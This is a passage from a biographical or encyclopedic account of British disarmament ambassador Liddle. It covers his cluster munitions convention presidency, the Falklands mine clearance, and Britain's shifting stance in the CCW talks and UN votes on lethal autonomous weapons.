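Liddle took part in the recruiting himself, inviting South-East Asian diplomats to a lunchtime discussion at the British mission in New York that October. Britain also worked with the convention's support staff on a strategy for approaching governments. None of this produced a new member during his term. The convention had 110 parties in 2020 and still had 110 when they met in August 2022, according to *Meeting Flags Cluster Munitions Harm in Ukraine* (Abramson, 2022). Liddle told that meeting that countries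 outside the convention cited legal, military and resource constraints, and that persuading them could feel like "an uphill struggle" (Liddle, 2022, *Opening Remarks*).

Britain had been funding research by the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, and Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, into ways to finance clearance. One option was an impact bond, under which private investors pay for the clearance and a donor repays them if the work achieves agreed results. Liddle told the meeting that a conference at Wilton Park in March 2022 had been the highlight of this effort, which had not yet gone beyond research and discussion.

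He had more to report on how the convention was run. In May 2022 he chaired its first meeting between annual conferences since 2015. He consulted members on how to recruit the director of the support staff and put a draft decision to them in August. A new form for members' transparency reports needed more time.

The annual meeting ran from 30 August to 2 September 2022. Members gave Chad, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Chile more time to clear their land, and chose an Iraqi ambassador as the next president. They also had to decide what to say about Ukraine. The Cluster Munition Monitor, a campaigners' research project, had counted at least 689 casualties from cluster munition attacks there in the first half of 2022. It had found 149 casualties worldwide in all of 2021, all from leftover munitions. Russian forces were responsible for the vast majority of cluster munition use in Ukraine, according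 to Abramson. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belonged to the convention.

Members had disagreed for years about whether to name specific cases of use. In 2022 they agreed to express "grave concern" about Ukraine and to condemn any use by any actor, but the passages that Abramson quotes do not say who had used the weapons there. The British presidency had been similarly careful in a statement on 2 March, which referred to reports of cluster munitions "in the Russian invasion of Ukraine" and called on all users to stop. The Foreign Office issued the statement without naming a speaker, but the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munitions Use in Ukraine 2022* (2022) attributes it to Liddle. Speaking for Britain in the First Committee that October, Liddle said that the presidency had expressed concern at "Russia's repeated use", which was more direct than the wording of the March statement.

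The war also weakened support for the ban. In July 2023 the United States, which is not a party, began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. The UK government (2025) said it had worked for a different outcome but blamed the withdrawals on Russia's invasion. It accepted that countries bordering Russia had reason to feel threatened.

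### Clearing the Falkland Islands

Liddle's best evidence that Britain kept its own promises came from a separate treaty, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. In November 2020 he told its members that Britain had finished clearing the mines left in the Falkland Islands by the 1982 war with Argentina, and had now fulfilled its clearance obligation. Wendy Morton, a Foreign Office minister, had announced the completion to Parliament two days before the government published his speech. In the speech, *Anti-personnel mine ban convention*, Liddle explained that Britain and Argentina had first spent six years on a joint feasibility study, which they completed in 2007. Contractors then took 11 years to clear 122 minefields covering more than 23 square kilometres, including mines under ten-metre sand dunes and in peat bogs.

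The work finished more than three years before the March 2024 deadline, but the treaty had originally given Britain until 2009, and other members had extended the deadline twice. When it asked for the first extension, the UK government argued that the minefields had caused no civilian casualties since 1982 and did negligible harm to the islanders.

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom* notes that researchers also suspected there were cluster munition remnants in the same minefields, but that Britain never reported any under the cluster munitions convention. Britain did report that a private organisation had found a forgotten stockpile in the UK, and Liddle (2021), in *Reaffirming the determination to put an end to the suffering*, said the munitions had since been destroyed.

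In May 2021, six months after the clearance ended, an anti-vehicle mine washed up on a Falklands beach. The following month, Britain told the mine ban treaty's members in its *Statement on Implementation of Article 5* (2021) that tides had swept some mines out to sea and might bring more back.

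## The talks on lethal autonomous weapons

During Liddle's years in Geneva, campaigners wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They wanted supportive governments to negotiate it among themselves, without waiting for the largest military powers, as governments had done with the bans on land mines and cluster munitions. Britain opposed a treaty and wanted to keep the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any party can block a decision.

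### The expert group and its principles

The convention's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, they gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and ambassadors lead many of the delegations.

States have not agreed on how broadly to define an autonomous weapon. Navies already use guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once a sailor has switched them on. A broad definition would include those guns, while a narrow one would cover only future machines with much more independence.

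The group met twice in 2018, in April and from 27 to 31 August, according to the UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Liddle had been in Geneva for about a month when the second session began. Delegates from 88 states attended that session and approved the report at 1.15 in the morning, after the session should have ended, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the United Nations in Britain and belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was disappointed that the group recommended only continuing its existing mandate.

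The group also agreed on ten non-binding Guiding Principles that August. Some affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether a new weapon is lawful. Others deal with hacking, the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and protecting peaceful uses of the technology.

An eleventh principle, added in 2019, allows people and machines to interact in different ways and at different stages of a weapon's life, provided that any use of the weapon complies with the law. A government can therefore argue that people exercise control when they design a weapon and set its limits, as well as when it fires. Campaigners wanted stricter rules on the moment of attack.

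### Who spoke for Britain

Liddle headed the British delegation in 2019, according to the UN's *List of participants* (2019). His alternate was Lieutenant Colonel David Walker, who worked on conventional weapons policy at the Ministry of Defence. Six of the ten delegates worked in defence, including a second lieutenant colonel in a legal post and two scientific advisers. Liddle's deputy, Simon Cleobury, came from the mission in Geneva, as did an attaché and an intern.

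The list does not show who spoke. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) includes seven British interventions that year, each marked only "Mr.", which fits eight of the ten delegates. Liddle may have made some of them, but so may Cleobury, Walker or one of the scientists. Liddle did not give all of Britain's statements in 2021, because women gave some of them, including four on 29 September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). Because so many defence officials attended, he probably left much of the technical argument to them.

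The same uncertainty affects Britain's speeches in New York. Liddle gave the statement on conventional weapons in the First Committee in 2019, but a legal counsellor from the Geneva mission gave it in 2025 (Macrory, 2025, *Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*). The UK government published the 2018 statement as *UNGA 73 First Committee* without naming a speaker. It is the bluntest account of the British position from these years, opposing any "legal instrument or ban" that would hold back legitimate technology. Liddle was in New York for the committee that month and may have read it out. The statement was British policy either way, but nothing shows that the words were his.

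### Liddle's own account

Liddle listed lethal autonomous weapons among his priorities in his first blog post. He wrote about them most fully on the FCDO blog in September 2019, calling the subject "a hugely complex area". Delegates spent much of their time trying to understand machine learning and its possible military uses. They also discussed how far existing law covers those uses, and what else governments should do "to develop" that law.

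That last question sounds more open than Britain's 2018 statement, but Liddle was describing the group's discussion and did not say how Britain would answer.

He also complained about the lack of time. The parties had agreed to only seven days of meetings in 2019, down from ten the year before. Just two were in August, and the second ran until 3.15 the next morning. Even so, the group recommended the eleventh principle and a two-year programme of work leading up to the convention's review conference in 2021. Liddle called these "important developments" and wrote that they showed "we are collectively making progress".

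Liddle told the First Committee much the same that October. He welcomed the group's progress and its longer mandate, and looked forward to the parties formally endorsing the principles (*UN General Assembly 74th Session, First Committee*). He did not repeat the previous year's objection to a ban, although British policy had not changed.

In January 2020 he wrote on the FCDO blog that the group was now supposed to make recommendations on the "normative and operational framework", meaning what rules or standards should apply and how armed forces should put them into practice. By June he was warning there that pandemic travel restrictions would make it hard to bring experts to Geneva in August. The group held one week of talks that year, in September and partly online, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons* (2021). The convention's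 annual meeting in November, which would have set the next year's schedule, did not take place.

In *Disarmament in 2021*, Liddle (2021) attributed the delay to objections to online expert meetings, but did not name the countries that objected. He had some sympathy with the preference for meeting in person, writing that "diplomacy is a face-to-face business". His own focus in conventional weapons that year would be cluster munitions. In March, Liddle reported that the government had promised in its Integrated Review to balance the opportunities of new technologies with controls at home and abroad, but he did not mention weapons that choose their own targets. He did not mention them in *UK statement* (Liddle, 2021) either, his speech opening Britain's part in that October's First Committee.

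His delegation was more active than this suggests. The group met three times in the second half of 2021, and Britain spoke about 20 times during the five-day December session, according to Reaching Critical Will's list. The members still could not agree on a report, so the chair issued a summary under his own responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

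A week later the review conference extended the group's work for another year, with ten days of meetings. The group was to consider proposals and work out possible measures by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*. Liddle considered this the conference's main result. In January 2022 he wrote on the FCDO blog that the group would move on from discussing principles. He acknowledged that some governments and campaigners had wanted to start negotiating a treaty at once, but argued that the group's new task would force everyone, whatever their view, "to put their ideas on the table".

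The campaigners saw the same conference as a failure. In *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". In February, Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the talks had "more than run their course" after eight years and urged supporters of a treaty to negotiate elsewhere. One model it recommended was the Convention on Cluster Munitions, of which Liddle was then president.

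Liddle was right that the mandate would bring out proposals. By November 2023, delegations had submitted more than 15 proposals in two years, ranging from binding treaties to voluntary measures, according to the American delegate quoted in the UN's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). But the mandate did not change how the group made decisions, and governments that wanted no new law could submit their own proposals without accepting anyone else's.

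### Existing law and human involvement

Throughout the talks, Britain mainly argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not launch an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties, including Britain, to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The campaign group Article 36 is named after this provision.

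The law requires judgements but does not specify how far a commander may leave them to software. An officer might, for example, send out a drone to search an area for several hours and attack whatever matches its description of a tank. The officer would have to judge the likely harm to civilians before knowing when or exactly where the drone would strike. Supporters of a treaty wanted it to limit the area, the time and the kinds of target in such cases. Britain thought armed forces could deal with these cases by applying existing law properly.

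In *UK policy on autonomous weapons* (2020), Richard Moyes of Article 36 found more common ground than this suggests. He thought Britain's contributions to the Geneva talks gave useful detail on how people should control weapons that use sensors and computer calculations to apply force, but that its official line, that no new law was needed, obscured this. Britain had also seen possible merit in a code of conduct, and wanted more work on putting the Guiding Principles into practice. Its preference for standards of conduct over prohibitions resembled its approach to outer space.

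Campaigners pressed the same point in a letter to Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, in November 2020, before the group's next meeting. Article 36 was encouraged that the reply put human control at the centre of international discussion, but disappointed that it hardly explained what benefits Britain expected from the technology.

The British government had long said that it did not possess fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing them. This promise was easy to keep, because the Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. In November 2021 ministers replaced this with a position that UNA-UK considered more ambiguous. According to UNA-UK's account of a House of Lords debate, the new position did not rule out using lethal force without a human "in the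 loop" (a person who approves each attack) if the government judged this appropriate in a particular context.

Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on artificial intelligence, called the minister's refusal to rule out such weapons "disappointing". Later that month Lord Browne proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required the government to review what AI weapons meant for British forces and what Britain was doing to regulate them internationally. He withdrew it after the debate. UNA-UK (2022) published a January 2022 letter to the government complaining that Britain seemed to have weakened its position and asking for a commitment that publicly funded research would never be used in a lethal autonomous weapon.

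In June 2022, the Ministry of Defence set out its position more fully in a policy on military AI. The policy opposed creating or using weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The policy therefore rejected weapons with no human involvement but allowed some that would choose and attack a target without further approval. This did set a limit, but governments could disagree about almost any case near it, and Britain would decide for itself what the context required.

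### A ban without a definition

Campaigners complained that Britain was helping to block a treaty. Because the talks required consensus, Britain's opposition alone would have been enough to stop one, but dropping it would have achieved little while Russia and the United States also objected. The government replied that a ban was premature because states had not agreed what they would be banning.

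That was a reasonable concern, since a loose definition might cover many existing weapons. It was a weaker argument against starting negotiations, because governments often settle definitions by negotiating. Britain took part in the talks that led to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, where the definition of a cluster munition was one of the main issues negotiated.

In March 2023 Britain also backed a definition when it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The articles define these weapons as systems that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets "with lethal force" without further action by an operator. This definition is much broader than the one in the British doctrine of 2017, and probably covers some weapons already in service. Article 36 (2023) objected to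 the word "lethal", because death is a possible result of using any weapon, not a feature of certain weapons.

Most of the draft restates existing law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It would also prohibit designing such weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no commander was responsible. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but governments would have to take precautions such as legal reviews, testing and training.

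The European Union also wanted to combine prohibitions with regulation. In October 2023 its representative told the First Committee that it supported a "two-tier approach" and that people must control these weapons and remain accountable for using force, according to the UN's *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023). The seven countries' draft had a similar structure, but its prohibitions added little to what the law already forbade. The American delegate said that it was too early to negotiate a binding treaty, and that governments needed to do this work before they could do so responsibly.

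The draft shows that Britain had moved from opposing a new instrument in 2018 to proposing text that governments could in principle turn into one. No source describes Liddle's part in this. He was still ambassador, but officials in London and the other six capitals would have had to approve the text.

### The vote in New York

Britain had also shown some willingness to discuss the subject outside the CCW. In October 2022 Austria organised the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee. Seventy states signed it, including France, Germany, Japan and, after lobbying by campaigners, Britain. In *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action*, UNA-UK welcomed Britain's signature as a commitment to work towards internationally agreed rules and limits.

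Austria went further a year later with a draft resolution asking the UN Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others on autonomous weapons and report back. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* had urged the British government to support action in the General Assembly, arguing that the CCW talks had stalled after a decade even though governments had moved closer on policy.

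The First Committee voted on the draft on 1 November 2023. Russia opposed it, seeing it as an attempt to undermine the expert group and move the subject to a body where Russia had no veto. It also complained that the text focused on risks, arguing that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. The United States voted in favour but said it would not support a parallel process. India voted against the draft. It was also the only country to oppose an early paragraph that 148 others, including Britain, voted to keep.

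Britain also voted to keep two paragraphs that Russia wanted removed. Iran, which abstained on the resolution, objected that one brought in human rights and the other welcomed regional meetings that had excluded some states. The British delegation did not explain its position before the voting. The committee adopted the whole text by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Britain voted for it both times.

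Voting for the report on autonomous weapons did not commit Britain to supporting a treaty. Britain had followed up a similar report on outer space by proposing a working group, but on autonomous weapons it was content to support the report while any negotiations stayed in Geneva.

### After Liddle

The UK government's 2024 response to the resolution, *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, began with the wider effects of AI. It argued that to maintain stability in a more competitive world, states committed to peace would need to embrace the technology's opportunities.

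By then the expert group had a stronger mandate, running to 2026, to draft elements of an instrument by consensus without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. This let supporters of a treaty and governments that wanted something weaker work on the same text. At the UN in New York on 12 May 2025, an Australian diplomat, Minehan (2025), welcomed the group's progress on behalf of 21 countries, including Britain, France and Germany.

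That September, France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were among 42 states, led by Brazil, that declared the draft elements ready for formal negotiations. Britain did not join the declaration. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, pointed out that the negotiations would take place in the CCW, the forum Britain had repeatedly said it preferred.

This criticism was more serious than the earlier ones. Britain could no longer object that campaigners wanted to bypass the large military powers, because the proposal would have left each of them with a veto. The argument about definitions also had little force left, since Britain had co-sponsored a definition in 2023. Britain could still object to the draft's content or doubt that Russia and the United States would accept it. In a paper for the convention's 2025 annual meeting, the UK government (2025)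 called the group's discussions "constructive and detailed".

The group met again in 2026, and the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026) records its second session that year. The group's mandate required it to finish in time for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, due that year, where a single party could still stop negotiations from starting.
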